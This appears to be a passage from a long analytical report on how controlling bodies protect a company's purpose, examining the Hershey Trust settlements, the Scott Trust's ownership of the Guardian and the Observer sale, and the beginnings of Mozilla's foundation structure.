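Fisher welcomed the injunction as a chance to consider "how a sale of Hershey Foods would affect the Hershey community", according to PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*. His television advertisements claimed he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. Thousands of the people who feared for those jobs could vote in the election for governor, unlike most of the school's pupils, who were too young, and children in other states who might have gone there.

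Klick and Sitkoff take the case as evidence that attorneys general intervene for political reasons. They cite the legal scholar Evelyn Brody, who repeats the joke that "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". Fisher lost the election by almost ten percentage points, but his incentive to oppose the sale was obvious at the time, and Rendell also opposed it.

Fisher's position was more consistent than the charge that he reversed himself suggests. His office had urged the trust to diversify but had not called for a sale of the company, and he offered the trustees other ways to reduce their risk. In court his lawyers conceded that the trust was imprudently concentrated but argued that it did not need to act within days or weeks. That argument would have justified a delay, but it is much harder to reconcile with the statute, which made every later sale of control more difficult.

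Only the trustees argued in court for the school's financial interest, and they had no personal stake in winning. The alumni association sided with the town, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the association had no right to sue the trustees. Klick and Sitkoff tentatively favour supervisors with better incentives. Donors, for instance, can now sue to enforce a charitable trust in almost half the states. But Milton Hershey died in 1945 and had no children, so a donor's right to sue would have been of little use here.

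### When a controlling body should be able to sell

A controlling body that keeps a company only for its income should be able to sell when the proceeds would serve the charity better. The Wellcome Trust's trustees did so, selling their drug company in stages. This may bring in less than selling control all at once, but it lets trustees reduce their risk while they still have time to reconsider giving up control.

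Hershey's trustees could similarly sell nearly half of the trust company's holding and still keep its extra votes and control of the company. Yet the trust became more concentrated after 2002, and by 2016 Hershey stock made up more than two-thirds of its investments, according to Fortune (2016). The legal obstacles to selling control do not fully explain this, because the trust could have sold many shares while keeping control.

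The financial argument for a sale is much weaker when the company itself carries out the mission. If the Scott Trust put the Guardian up for sale, a high bid would show what the newspaper was worth to the buyer, but not whether the buyer would protect its independence. The same problem would arise at an AI developer whose controlling body insisted on expensive safety work. If the shares rose by 25 per cent on news that this body was giving up control, investors might be expecting the company to stop that work. By Klick and Sitkoff's method the rise would count as a gain, even though the controlling body existed to keep the safety work going.

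Founders can settle some of this in advance by requiring the foundation to keep control, as Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's did. This requirement stops a board from giving up the mission for a good price, but it also traps a charity in a failing business unless someone can release it. The Hershey deed gave the trustees broad power to invest and did not mention a sale of the company, so a judge and a candidate for governor ended up deciding how much the town's interests should count. A founding document could avoid this by stating whether the board may sell control, who must agree, and whether those people may consider anyone besides the charity's beneficiaries.

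## Reform by settlement: the Hershey Trust after 2002

After the blocked sale of 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general opened two more inquiries into the Hershey trust, which ended in settlements in 2013 and 2016. In each case, the trustees accepted new rules, the attorney general closed the inquiry, and no court ruled on whether the trustees had done anything wrong. Attorneys general also negotiated terms with OpenAI in 2025.

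The trust company manages the money and a separate board of managers runs the school, but the same people sit on both boards. So when the school's managers approve how the trust company votes its shares, they are approving their own decisions.

### A golf course and three paid seats

In 2006 the trust company bought Wren Dale, a golf club next to the school, for $12 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013), this was two to three times the trust company's own appraisal. About fifty local investors had backed the club, which lost $942,061 in its first two full years. One investor, Richard Lenny, was still chief executive of the chocolate company and sat on the board that approved the purchase, as Fernandez and Keith reported in *Board member sues powerful Hershey School, claims he's being denied financial records* (2021).

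The trustees then spent another $5 million on a clubhouse with a restaurant and bar. The school described the course as "buffer land" for pupils' safety and said that soaring land prices justified the cost.

The trustees' own pay had also risen, from $35,000 a year in 2002 to between $100,000 and $130,000 in 2011, according to a lawsuit brought that year by Robert Reese, the trust company's president and a member of its board. Trustees could earn more by joining the boards of the businesses the trust controlled. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general (and not the Richard Zimmerman who testified in 2002), earned about $500,000 a year from his seats at the trust company, the chocolate company and the trust's hotel and amusement-park business. Since the trustees controlled the votes at both businesses, a trustee who wanted one of these seats had a reason to stay on good terms with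 the other trustees.

Tom Corbett, the attorney general in 2010 and later governor, opened his inquiry after The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the golf course. His office's routine supervision had not uncovered any of this. Reese's lawsuit also alleged that nobody had done a financial analysis to support the price. He later dropped the suit, citing his failing eyesight, though Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* links his withdrawal to the loss of his board seat. The inquiry continued without public hearings.

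### The settlement of 2013

Kathleen Kane inherited the inquiry when she became attorney general and settled it less than five months later, in May 2013. Her office found too little evidence to establish a breach of duty and concluded that the golf course's price "was consistent with the property's fair market value" (quoted in Hershey Trust Company 2013). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the appraisal. Kane's office justified the price partly by the school's long-term plans for the land. By then the school had decided to close the course and build student homes there, although it already had more than 1,000 acres of farmland nearby.

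The settlement did not require anyone to repay money. The trustees accepted lower pay, limits on holding several Hershey board seats, and a requirement to give the attorney general a month's notice before any large property deal. They and their families could no longer donate to candidates for attorney general or for judge of the local Orphans' Court, a sensible rule because only those two offices could realistically discipline the charity. Some observers called the settlement a "whitewash", but the school's alumni association welcomed it.

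### The return of the attorney general

By February 2016 the attorney general's office was writing to the trust again, asking it to cut the trustees' pay. The office suspected the trustees of breaking the 2013 pay limits, according to *Attorney General Hershey Trust reach tentative deal* (Fernandez, 2016).

The trustees were also investigating one another. The son of Robert Cavanaugh, a former chairman, earned about $13,000 as a summer intern at one of the trust's outside money managers. The board paid a law firm $650,000 to find out whether this broke its conflict-of-interest policy. That came to about $38,000 per page of the firm's report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016). Another firm received $3 million to investigate possible insider trading in Hershey shares by two trustees. Both reports cleared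 the people concerned.

Four trustees resigned in less than a year, one of them three months after her appointment. Leaked records showed $362,000 in spending on travel, meals and lodging over two and a half years, including $18,000 for a weekend meeting at a New York hotel. The attorney general's office pressed three trustees to leave because they had served longer than the customary ten years. The office could have asked the Orphans' Court to remove them, as Reuters' *Another Director of Hershey's Controlling Trust Quit* (2016) noted, but it wanted a voluntary agreement.

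Several weaknesses in the 2013 settlement help to explain this. Its published terms included no limit on tenure, so the longest-serving trustees stayed. Part of each trustee's pay depended on the number of long meetings, which made the total hard to predict and gave a quarrelling board a small financial incentive to meet more often. The conflict-of-interest policy banned gifts from suppliers but left the trustees to decide what else counted as a conflict, and they hired expensive lawyers to advise them.

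### The two settlements compared

Kane announced the second agreement on 29 July 2016. Her deputy signed it because her law licence was suspended while she awaited trial. She resigned in August after her conviction for leaking secret criminal files and lying about it. FOX43 published her office's summary of the terms, and Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* compared them with the earlier ones.

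| Subject | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of service | No limit in the published terms | One-year terms, up to ten years, with one possible extra year; no re-election in the year a trustee turns 75 or later |
| Departures | None | Cavanaugh, Joseph Senser and James Nevels by 31 December 2016; James Mead and Velma Redmond by 31 December 2017 |
| Basic pay | $30,000, plus $4,500 for each board meeting of more than four hours | $110,000, or at most $80,000 for a trustee who also sits on the chocolate or resort company's board |
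| Extra pay | $10,000 for the chair, $5,000 for committee chairs | Up to $30,000 for the chair, up to $10,000 for committee chairs |
| Pay rises | Only after a study by a firm acceptable to the attorney general | Limited to the federal cost-of-living adjustment |
| Board size | No figure in the published terms | "Best efforts" to reach 13 |
| Performance evaluation | None in the published terms | Every trustee, every year |
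| New trustees | "Best efforts" to find experts in child care, residential education, investment and property | Same, plus 30 days' written notice to the attorney general, with the candidate's résumé and any ties to sitting trustees |
| Other Hershey boards | At most three trustees at the chocolate company and one at the resort company; nobody at both | At most three at the chocolate company; nobody at both; 30 days' notice before a trustee takes a paid resort seat |
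| Staff | No rule in the published terms | No board pay for employees; school president and trust company chief executive barred from the chocolate company's board |
| Property deals | 30 days' notice above $250,000, and for long leases | Kept |
| Conflicts of interest | No favours over $100 from suppliers; no special personal deals with them | Kept, with a ban on profiting from undisclosed information and on asking staff to help relatives find jobs at the trust's business partners |
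| Reports | Annual report to the attorney general on admissions, programmes and safety | Kept |

Many of these clauses respond to a particular scandal. After the golf course purchase, the 2013 agreement introduced a requirement to give notice of property deals, and the 2016 agreement forbids almost exactly what Cavanaugh's son was said to have benefited from. Such rules are easy to apply if the same problem recurs, but they give little protection against the next one, which will probably be different.

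The 2016 agreement was firmest on the five departures, for which it gave names and dates. Cavanaugh and Senser had joined in 2001 and Redmond, the chair, in 2003. The trust had promised in 1994, also to settle an attorney general's investigation, that nobody would serve more than two five-year terms, but all three had stayed longer. Nevels and Mead had joined in 2007, so they left at about the ten-year mark. Kane let Redmond stay until the end of 2017 for continuity, which brought Redmond's service to about fourteen years.

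The pay clause is weaker than it looks. Under the 2013 scale, an ordinary trustee would have had to attend eighteen long meetings in a year to reach the new limit of $110,000. The limit is also within the range that Reese had complained about in 2011. Robert Heist, the lowest-paid trustee in the tax returns that The Philadelphia Inquirer tabulated, had received $405,278 over four years, or about $101,000 a year, so the limit allowed him a raise.

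A few others received much more, such as Nevels, who was paid $2.4 million in the same four years. Most of this probably came from other Hershey boards, whose fees the settlement did not limit. A trustee who joined the chocolate company's board lost $30,000 of the trust company's fee but kept whatever the chocolate company paid. Still, an outsider can check a fixed fee much more easily than one that varies with the number of meetings.

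Accounts of the notice clause differ. Fernandez and Keith describe it as a power to approve new trustees, and Reuters' *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016) calls it a 30-day window to object. The attorney general's own summary mentions only notice, not a veto. The trustees still choose their own successors, though an attorney general who disliked a candidate could complain or threaten to go to court.

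Critics thought the agreement was too soft. Joseph Berning, a former pupil who had campaigned for reform since the 1990s, objected to phrases such as "best efforts". He also complained that the trustees did not have to repay the legal fees, although the attorney general's office had asked them in February to pay for the conflict investigation. Kane's office decided repayment was "unwarranted". *New PA Attorney General Must Put an End to Hershey Trust Scandals*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argued that the 2013 agreement "had no teeth" and that the new one was probably worse.

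### The board since 2016

The critics were wrong about at least one clause, the promise to look for trustees who knew about education. The trustees had made the same promise in 1994 and 2013, but in 2016 The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the board still lacked such experts. In 2017 the board added Melissa Peeples-Fullmore, who runs a group of charter schools in Florida, and Jan Bergen, a hospital executive trained as a social worker. Dan Katzir, then head of a charter-school network in Los Angeles, joined in 2019, and Michelle Figlar, a former early-childhood teacher and state official, in 2023. The promise was as vague as it had been in 2013, when few seats were empty, but after 2016 the trustees had up to nine seats to fill, and the attorney general saw each candidate's résumé before the vote.

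Other recruits came from finance, including a former Goldman Sachs partner and the University of Pittsburgh's former chief investment officer. Several trustees, including the chair, Maria Kraus, are former pupils of the school. Pay may not have been essential to attract good candidates. When three new members joined after the settlement, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *$12.5B Hershey charity appoints 3 new members to oversight boards* reported that four prominent people with long board experience were willing to serve without pay.

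The ten-year limit seems to have held so far. Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors* lists no elected trustee who joined before 2016, and three new ones joined in 2026. The limit will be tested when the two longest-serving, James Brown and Diane Koken, reach ten years in 2026. They can stay for one more year only if the board uses the exception for continuity or "exceptional circumstances". Pay also appears to have stayed close to the agreed figure, since Fernandez and Keith put the minimum at $112,000 in 2021.

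The board now has seventeen members, including the school's president and the trust company's chief executive, who hold seats because of their jobs. It is as large as the board Judge Morgan criticised in 2002. The 2016 agreement set a target of thirteen members, and its published terms included no maximum.

Three trustees sit on the chocolate company's board, the most the settlement allows. One of them, Kraus, has chaired that board since August 2025 while also chairing the trust company, which is supposed to supervise the chocolate company's board. This breaks no rule, because the settlement limits only the number of seats trustees may hold.

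The most serious dispute since the settlement was over a trustee's access to detailed records of the school's spending. Heist, a former pupil who chaired the board from 2018 until the end of 2020, began asking for the records in September 2019 and sued the school for them in April 2021, while still a trustee. He wanted five years of invoices, purchase orders and payment confirmations for six budget lines, because he could not account for differences of millions of dollars between the budget and actual spending. The school replied that it had already given him extensive financial information and called his requests "a fishing expedition". At a hearing that August, a judge pressed for details of the dispute, as Keith and Fernandez reported in *Have they locked the doors?* (2021).

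Heist had recently chaired the board, yet he believed he could not get the records he needed to supervise the school. His claims do not prove that anyone wasted money. A lawyer told Fernandez and Keith that directors of a Pennsylvania nonprofit are generally entitled to see its books. The settlements required the trustees to report to the attorney general every year, but the published terms did not say how a trustee in the minority could get information from the school's staff. Reese and Heist both went to court while on the board, but the former pupils' association has no right to sue.

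### Mondelez's two approaches

Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits and Cadbury chocolate, tried to buy The Hershey Company in June 2016, while the trustees were negotiating the second settlement. It offered $107 a share, or $23 billion, half in cash and half in its own stock, and promised to protect jobs, keep the headquarters in Hershey and take the Hershey name. The Hershey Company's board refused without giving a public reason, but people familiar with its deliberations told Reuters that it thought the price was too low for the trust to consider seriously.

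Mondelez returned in August and indicated that it might pay $115 a share. According to Gulf News' *Cadbury owner abandons pursuit of Hershey*, Hershey replied that the trust could not consider an offer until its new board was in place the following year. It said talks would then have to start at $125 or more. Mondelez gave up, and Hershey's shares fell 11.4 per cent to $99 in after-hours trading.

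The episode came too early to test the reformed board, since most of its members had not yet joined. But because so many trustees were being replaced at once, the controlling body was in no position for several months to decide whether to sell its largest asset. A settlement could avoid this by staggering the departures further, though the trustees whom the attorney general wanted to remove would then stay longer.

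Some observers expected new trustees with financial experience to be more open to a sale. Reuters' *The Hershey Trust Will Discuss a Major Board Overhaul This Week* (2016) quoted Robert Sitkoff, who had studied the 2002 affair with Klick, criticising the trust's "breathtaking concentration" in one stock. But both candidates in that autumn's election for attorney general took positions unfavourable to Mondelez: the Republican had "serious reservations" about a sale, and the Democrat, Josh Shapiro, promised to protect the company from Wall Street investors. Any new trustee who favoured selling would have had to deal with whichever candidate won.

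Mondelez approached Hershey again in late 2024, when at least ten of the trust's trustees had joined since the settlement. The trust rejected the preliminary offer as too low, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Hershey's Main Owner Rejects Mondelez's Offer as Too Low* (2024). CNBC reported that the trust wanted "more money". Mondelez then announced that it would buy back up to $9 billion of its shares and focus on small acquisitions.

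If those reports are right, the trustees treated the offer as a question of price, as owners of an income-generating company would be expected to. Their response was calmer than the public auction of 2002, but it is weak evidence that reform had improved their judgement. The price has not become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether refusing it was wise, and the old board might have refused it too. Even a higher offer would have had to satisfy the 2002 law if the attorney general objected.

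### The money the school does not spend

The trust had about $800 million in unspent income in 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No candy-coating lack of charity at Hershey School* (2016). By 2020 that had grown by half, to about $1.2 billion, despite the new limits on pay and tenure.

The fullest account of this surplus is Fernandez and Keith's *America's richest school serves low-income kids* (2021), which drew on twenty years of tax documents. The school spent an average of 2.2 per cent of its total wealth each year, while endowments and foundations typically spend 4 to 5 per cent. Enrolment doubled between 1999 and 2019, to roughly 2,100 pupils, but the endowment nearly quadrupled.

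The trustees reply that the deed requires the school to last forever and allows them to spend only the trust's income, such as dividends, rents and interest. They count $16 billion of the trust's $17.4 billion as principal that they cannot spend. This makes the comparison with ordinary endowments somewhat unfair, because those can also spend investment gains. But the restriction does not explain why the trust did not spend all of its income.

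A 1998 Pennsylvania law also gives the trustees a way around the restriction. It lets a charitable trust define its income as a fixed percentage, between 2 and 7 per cent, of the market value of its assets averaged over at least three years. The trustees can adopt this policy by a vote, without asking a court. In 1999 one of them testified that the board had chosen 3 per cent, but the board never put the policy into effect. Fernandez and Keith calculate that the policy would have given the school another $166 million to spend in 2019 alone.

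After winning the 2016 election for attorney general, Shapiro made the surplus a priority. Under pressure from him, the charity announced in 2020 that it would spend $350 million on six preschools across Pennsylvania, which would eventually serve 900 poor children. A court relaxed the deed's requirement that the school stay in the Hershey area. The preschools were probably a greater gain for children than anything in the two settlements, and Shapiro obtained them through persuasion backed by his general power to supervise charities.

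The same court-approved plan set aside almost $900 million as an emergency reserve, enough to run the boarding school for 2.7 years. This made about three-quarters of the accumulated surplus unavailable for expansion. Charities usually keep a year's expenses or less. The school says it needs a larger reserve because it has only one source of revenue, a reasonable concern for a trust so dependent on one company. But a smaller reserve would be enough if the trustees sold some of their Hershey shares.

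An attorney general can verify a trustee's fee or length of service from a document. It takes judgement about education and risk to decide how many children the school should take or how large a reserve it needs, and the Hersheys left that judgement to the trustees. A regulator who made those decisions would in effect be running the charity. A minimum spending rate would be less intrusive, because the trustees would still choose how to spend the money, and it would be about as easy to check as a pay cap. The 1998 law already supplied a range of rates, but Shapiro's office said the charity could choose whether to use it.

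## Writing the purpose into a company's constitution: the Scott Trust and the Guardian

The Hershey settlements had some force because an attorney general could take the trustees to court. No public official has that power over the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian. In 2008 its trustees replaced the ageing trust with a company and wrote the trust's purpose into the company's constitution, which in Britain means its memorandum and articles of association. That constitution is the Scott Trust's main legal protection against mission drift.

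### Two trusts that could not last

C. P. Scott edited the Manchester Guardian for 57 years and bought it in 1907. He died in January 1932, and his son Ted, who had followed him as editor, drowned that April. Another death in the family could have brought a tax bill large enough to force the sale of the paper. In 1936 Ted's brother John handed his shares to trustees and gave up his financial interest in them. Gavin Simonds, a barrister who advised him, warned that it was repugnant to English law for an owner to divest himself of his property.

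The trustees drew up a new deed in 1948 because changes in tax law had cast doubt on the old one. Until then, John Scott had chosen the trustees himself. He now passed that power to them, which made the board self-perpetuating.

In 1966 Laurence Scott, who chaired the newspaper company, wanted to merge the struggling Guardian with The Times. The editor, Alastair Hetherington, opposed the merger, and the trustees, led by Laurence's cousin Richard Scott, kept the paper independent. The trust overruled its own company's chairman for the sake of its purpose, though a merger may have looked financially safer.

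Under English law, only a charitable trust can last forever. The Scott Trust was not charitable, because it existed to support a commercial newspaper with a liberal outlook, and a charity may not have a political purpose. Non-charitable trusts are subject to the rule against perpetuities, which judges developed to stop people from tying up property indefinitely after their deaths. A trust made in 1948 could usually last no longer than 21 years after the death of the last survivor among certain people alive when it began. If that person died in 2020, for example, the trust would have to end by 2041. Somebody would then own the shares outright and could sell the newspaper.

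The rule does not limit how long a company can keep its own property, because a company is a legal person with no natural lifespan. The trustees' new company dates from 24 September 2008, according to Companies House, and became The Scott Trust Limited nine days later, though it is not legally a trust. It took over the trustees' shares in Guardian Media Group, the operating company.

### The purpose and the shares

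The Scott Trust's *Governance Framework* (2025) reproduces the company's main object, which is to "secure and preserve the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". Directors must take into account how the trust has pursued this object in the past. They may also promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, but only as far as this is consistent with the main object.

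This wording leaves a lot to the directors' judgement. It puts the Guardian ahead of other journalism but does not rank the paper's finances against its independence, and the two can conflict when a large advertiser objects to a story. A fuller statement of the purpose, in a document on Discover Leveson, describes a quality national newspaper with no party affiliation, faithful to its liberal tradition and run as a "profit-seeking enterprise". Directors could more easily be caught breaking that version than the shorter one, which is easier to keep for ever partly because it allows so many decisions.

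The company may not pay dividends, and its profits go back into journalism. It still needs shareholders, because a company limited by shares must have members, who vote on its constitution. According to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), five of the directors hold the 1,000 shares equally and "on a non-beneficial basis", so they have votes but no personal claim on the money. A director who leaves the board must immediately transfer any shares to another director.

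The five shareholders cannot get around the ban on dividends by winding up the company and keeping its net assets, which exceed £1.2 billion. Shareholders normally divide whatever is left when a company closes, but these five do not hold their shares for their own benefit. Companies of this kind usually also require any surplus to go to an organisation with similar aims.

### How permanent the purpose is

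An English company can ordinarily change its articles by special resolution, which needs 75 per cent of the votes. The Companies Act 2006 lets a company entrench chosen articles by making them harder to change, for instance by requiring 90 per cent of the votes or the consent of a particular person. But the members can always amend an entrenched article if they all agree, and in some circumstances a court can too.

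The Scott Trust's members are the five directors who hold 200 shares each. Any four of them have 80 per cent of the votes, enough to pass a special resolution, while three have only 60 per cent. The strongest entrenchment that English law permits would require all five to agree, so entrenching the purpose can add at most one vote to the number needed to change it.

The 2008 conversion allowed the Scott Trust to continue indefinitely as a company, whereas a trust of its kind has to end. But it also let the company's members rewrite its purpose, while trustees can alter a trust deed only if the deed gives them that power. The five shareholders have little reason to change the purpose, since they would gain no money by it. They would also have to do it publicly, because a change to a company's objects takes effect only when Companies House registers it.

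If changing a company's purpose requires a unanimous vote of its members, the company can make that purpose more secure by giving a share to somebody outside the board. The other members would then need that person's agreement to change it. Reuters did something similar in 1984. A separate company holds a single "founders share" in the news agency's parent, with enough voting power to block changes that threaten the agency's independence.

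### The board and the editor

The Scott Trust's board appoints its own members. According to Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on the trust, this power comes from article 63, and neither staff nor readers have a vote. The directors could give them one only with the approval of 75 per cent of the board.

The board nevertheless includes people with different connections to the newspaper. According to the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* statement, the board in 2018 had a chair, the Guardian's editor-in-chief, its chief executive, one of its journalists, a member of the Scott family and seven independent directors. The directors approved every appointment to the trust's board, some senior appointments at Guardian Media Group, and the group's large investments and disposals.

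Each board's chair also attends the other board's meetings as a non-voting observer. The trust's chair can hear how the company's directors reach a decision without waiting for the managers' account, and the company's chair can hear what worries the trustees. At Hershey, by contrast, one person chairs both the trust company and the chocolate company.

The trust changed this board after a review that began in April 2021. The chief executive, Annette Thomas, was a full member until she resigned at the end of June, according to the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2021), but her interim successor could attend meetings only by invitation. Two independent directors, Emily Bell and Mary Ann Sieghart, moved from the trust's board to the media group's. Katharine Viner, the editor-in-chief, stayed on the trust's board.

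Giving the editor a seat on the trust's board makes sense for an owner whose purpose is editorial independence, but it creates a conflict of interest. The trust appoints the editor, Viner, and can dismiss her, so she belongs to the body that judges her work. If she loses her job, she also loses her seat. The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2022) records that two of the board's eight meetings in the year to April 2022 were only for non-executive directors' business. Such meetings give the other directors a chance to discuss the editor without her.

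The trust has rarely used its power over the editor. The Guardian has had only six editors since 1936, and one of them, Alan Rusbridger, stayed for twenty years. Staff have some say in the choice, but no formal power. When Rusbridger left in 2015, the journalists held a ballot, and the winner was guaranteed a place on the final shortlist. Viner won with just over half of the first-choice votes, and the trust then appointed her.

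The journalist's seat is also less democratic than it may sound. The nominations committee, which the Scott family's board member, Russell Scott, chaired in 2022, leads the search for directors, and the board approves them. The journalist knows how a decision will look in the newsroom and can ask questions that an outsider might miss. But a director must serve the company's purpose and cannot simply vote as colleagues wish, and the board can choose a journalist it expects to be agreeable.

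Most of the trust's directors receive £14,000 a year and the chair receives £68,000, both less than the $110,000 that an ordinary Hershey trustee may earn. In the year to March 2025 the group also paid five of the trust's directors a total of £92,000 for services, and £24,000 to the partner of a director. These sums are small, but a director who also works for the Guardian has more to lose by quarrelling with its managers.

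In March 2025 the board had twelve members, including the chair, Ole Jacob Sunde; Viner; Scott; and Haroon Siddique, who had taken over the journalist's seat in 2022. Members appear to serve five-year terms, renewable once. Scott, Stuart Proffitt and Vivian Schiller had joined in September 2015, and their terms were due to end in autumn 2025. That year City St George's, a university in London, announced that one of its professors, Jane Martinson, would join the board. She had been the Guardian's head of media and still wrote columns for it. Sunde was still chair in January 2026, and his term was due to end that summer.

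### The endowment

The company that John Scott put into trust also published the Manchester Evening News, whose profits helped support the Guardian for decades. Guardian Media Group later owned a much more valuable business, Auto Trader, which sold advertisements for used cars. The group sold almost half of Auto Trader's parent in 2007, its regional newspapers in 2010 and its radio stations in 2012. In 2014 it sold the rest of Auto Trader's parent for about £600 million. Much of the money from these sales went into an investment fund that now supports the Guardian.

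The trust treated these businesses much as the Wellcome trustees treated their drug company. Auto Trader was a source of income, so the trust could swap it for a diversified portfolio without giving up any part of its purpose.

The fund now belongs to a separate subsidiary of the trust, The Scott Trust Endowment Limited. The trust seems to have moved it out of the media group in the year to March 2024. The subsidiary's accounts show net assets of £1.1 million at the start of that year and a profit of £1,068.4 million during it, which is probably the transfer. Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report* (2025) describes the trust, the endowment and the operating business as three bodies with different roles. The newspaper's managers can get money from the fund only in amounts that the trust's board approves.

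The Guardian still spends more cash than it earns, though the gap is shrinking (2026 figures from Ponsford, 2026, *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*).

| Year to March | Revenue | Operating cash outflow | Endowment at year end | Outflow as share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £257.8m | £36.5m | £1,274.9m | 2.9% |
| 2025 | £275.9m | £24.3m | £1,246.3m | 1.9% |
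| 2026 | £282m | £17m | £1,350m | 1.3% |

At the 2026 rate, the endowment could cover the outflow for almost eighty years even if it earned nothing. This is a comfortable position for a newspaper, and it means the trust does not need outside shareholders. But the position is less secure than it looks, because the fund's value depends on the markets. In March 2025 about two-fifths of the fund was in assets without a ready market price, and it had shrunk by £28.6 million over the previous year.

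An endowment can also make managers complacent, since nobody will close the newspaper if it loses money. To counter this, the trust has set a target that the operating company should cover its running costs from its own revenue, while the endowment pays for investment in growth and protects the paper in bad years. The target isn't binding, and the Guardian had not met it by March 2026, but outsiders can follow its progress in the annual accounts.

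### The sale of the Observer

The Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791, had belonged to the Guardian's owners since 1993. In December 2024 they agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, a loss-making company led by James Harding, a former editor of The Times. Tortoise paid in cash and shares and promised to invest £25 million in the Observer over five years. The Scott Trust also put money into Tortoise, and ended up with 9 per cent of the company and a seat on its board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honour the trust's liberal values in its editorial code.

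Many Observer journalists feared for their futures under Tortoise. Insiders doubted that £25 million would be enough, according to Press Gazette's *Scott Trust appoints 13th member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision*. Staff at both papers accused the trust of betraying its commitment to the Observer. They went on strike on 4 and 5 December, the Guardian's first strike in more than fifty years, and again on 12 and 13 December. Between the two strikes, the owners announced an agreement in principle, and they signed the deal on 18 December.

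The trust replied that the two newspapers faced different problems and needed different solutions. It said the Observer would get new investment and the digital presence it lacked, while the Guardian could concentrate on its growth abroad. Anna Bateson, the media group's chief executive, warned that if the group kept the Observer, it would have to carry out an urgent review and face a "difficult decision" about the paper's future.

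The trust chose to sell the Observer when it could have afforded to invest in the paper itself. The investment Tortoise promised came to £5 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the trust's endowment. The best case for the sale was about priorities, and it is reasonable. The Observer depended on a declining print business and used money and management time that could have gone to the Guardian.

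The constitution supported the trust's decision to sell the Observer. Its main object names only the Guardian. The Observer came under the secondary aim of promoting liberal journalism, which the directors may pursue only when it is consistent with the main object. If they honestly believed that the sale would strengthen the Guardian, they were following the purpose. They had done the same in 2010 when they sold the Manchester Evening News, which had once kept the Guardian in business. The staff made a moral argument based on what they thought the owners had promised in 1993, but no clause in the articles supported it.

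For the same reason, the sale is only a partial test of how well the purpose is entrenched. It shows how narrowly a controlling body can read a fixed purpose when a closely related activity becomes expensive. It is poor evidence of what the directors would do if the Guardian itself needed more money than the endowment could provide, or if a buyer offered to fund its journalism in return for control.

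The seat for a journalist gave the staff little influence over the outcome, because Siddique had only one of the twelve votes and the strikers had none. The strikes made the decision more embarrassing for the trust and may have affected the details, but the second strike came after the owners had approved the sale in principle.

The Observer's new protections are weaker than its old ones. The trust used to control the newspaper's publisher and now holds 9 per cent of Tortoise, the company that bought it. Under English law, a shareholder normally needs more than 25 per cent of the votes to block a change to a company's articles. The trust can object from its seat on the board or rely on Tortoise's promises, but it can no longer replace the directors if Tortoise breaks those promises.

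The sale closed on 22 April 2025, so the Guardian's results for the following year include only about three weeks of the Observer. Revenue still rose by about 2 per cent, and the cash outflow fell by £7 million. These results fit the trust's prediction that the Guardian would do well on its own. But Ponsford credits the American operation with much of the growth, and the outflow was already falling before the sale.

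### Who can enforce the purpose

If the directors abandoned the Guardian's independence, perhaps by letting a donor choose its editor, they would breach their duties. Directors must act within their company's constitution, and where a company exists for some purpose other than its members' benefit, the Companies Act requires them to promote that purpose. But they owe these duties to the company, so the company has to sue them, and the directors normally decide whether it sues.

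The law usually lets shareholders act when a board will not. A shareholder can ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf, or for an order to stop the directors from breaking the constitution. But the Scott Trust's only shareholders are five of its directors. One of them could go to court against the other four, but three shareholders have enough votes to remove a director, unless the articles give that director extra votes. A director who leaves the board has to give up their shares, and would then probably lose the right to sue.

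Nobody else has a good claim to enforce the purpose. The articles are a contract between the company and its members, so readers and journalists cannot enforce them. The Charity Commission does not supervise the Scott Trust, because the trust isn't a charity. The Charity Commission's *The Guardian Foundation* covers a separate educational charity that the trust funds. The trust employs an independent readers' editor, who investigates complaints about the journalism but not about the owner's conduct.

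If a government official could sue the Guardian's owners for neglecting their purpose, that official would have power over a newspaper that reports on the government. The attorney general in the Hershey case was facing an election, and a British minister might use the power to discourage an unwelcome story. This would conflict with the Scott Trust's purpose, which is partly to keep politicians out. A court would be a safer judge, but someone would still have to bring the case. The founders could have given that right to a body that the directors do not appoint, such as an elected committee of the journalists or another press charity.

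Without such a body, enforcement depends on people who can hurt the Guardian commercially. Nearly two-thirds of its revenue comes from readers, and 1.3 million of them make regular digital payments. Most could read the website for free, so many presumably pay because they value the Guardian's independence, and they could stop if they no longer believed in it. The journalists are well placed to notice interference by the owner, and they can strike, resign or publish what they know. But neither group can remove the directors, and both can punish them only by damaging the newspaper the directors are supposed to protect.

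## A foundation and its wholly owned company: Mozilla's leadership crises

Like the Scott Trust, the Mozilla Foundation has no outside shareholders in its company to press for profits. But the Guardian has an endowment and more than a million paying readers, while Mozilla Corporation gets most of its money from search companies, mainly Google. Mitchell Baker also held senior posts in both the company and the foundation for much of the company's history.

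### Why the foundation created a company

Mozilla began in 1998 as a project to develop Netscape's web browser in public, with help from volunteers. Netscape's owner, AOL, closed the browser unit in July 2003. That month two of the project's leaders, Baker and Brendan Eich, set up the Mozilla Foundation with support from AOL. According to the foundation, this gave the project a body that could accept donations and would outlast any one volunteer's involvement.

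By August 2005, people had downloaded Firefox more than 75 million times (Mozilla Foundation, 2005). The browser had become commercially valuable, so the foundation protected its tax exemption by creating Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company, to develop and distribute its products. At first, about 36 people worked for the company and three for the foundation.

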